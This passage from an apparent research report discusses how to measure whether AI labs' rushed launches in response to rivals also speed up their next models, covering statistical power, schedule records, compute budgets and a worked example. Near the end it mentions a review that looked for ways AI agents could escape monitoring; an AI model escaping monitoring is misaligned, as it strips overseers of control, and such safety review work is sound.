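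The normal variation between gaps hides this difference. The five gaps between OpenAI's numbered GPT-5 models have a standard deviation of about 29 days. To have an 80% chance of telling a carry-over of zero from one of 100% at the 5% level, a researcher would need about

$$\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 29}{14}\right)^2 \approx 33$$

launches, all of them known to have come exactly 14 days early. At six a year, collecting them would take five and a half years. The company would also have to keep the same launch cycle all that time.

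None of the other methods measures when the next model was finished. Test scores come closest, but they are available only from a model's launch date, which the company may have shifted again in response to another company.

### The records that would measure it

In principle, internal records would be enough to calculate the carry-over. The most important is a dated schedule, saved before the rival's release, that gives the planned launch of the current model and the planned completion of the next one. The calculation also needs the date when training of the next model actually finished or, better, the day it first reached a fixed score on a fixed test, because developers keep training a model after its main run ends. The carry-over is the number of days by which the next model beat its schedule, divided by the number of days by which the current model beat its own.

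Suppose a company plans to launch its current model on 15 March and finish training the next on 1 July. After a rival's launch, it releases the current model on 1 March and finishes the next on 27 June. The launch came 14 days early and the next model four days early, a carry-over of 29%. But this calculation ignores ordinary delays. If the company usually launches ten days late and finishes training three weeks late, the launch came 24 days earlier than expected and the next model 25 days earlier, a carry-over of about 100%. So the researcher also needs old schedules from periods without a rival's release, to see how far plans normally slip.

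The third record is each project's budget of staff and computing power before and after the rival's release. It would reveal a speed-up even if the launch date did not change, and it would show where the extra chips came from. Taking them from customers, safety testing or long-term research would affect later models in very different ways.

Companies sometimes let outsiders examine their internal systems, as OpenAI did in a 2026 pilot review by METR and another safety group, Redwood Research. That review looked for ways AI agents could escape monitoring. A review of schedules would need the plans as they stood the day before each rival's release, but planners usually overwrite the old date when they update a shared calendar. Saving a copy of the calendar every week would fix this and take almost no effort.
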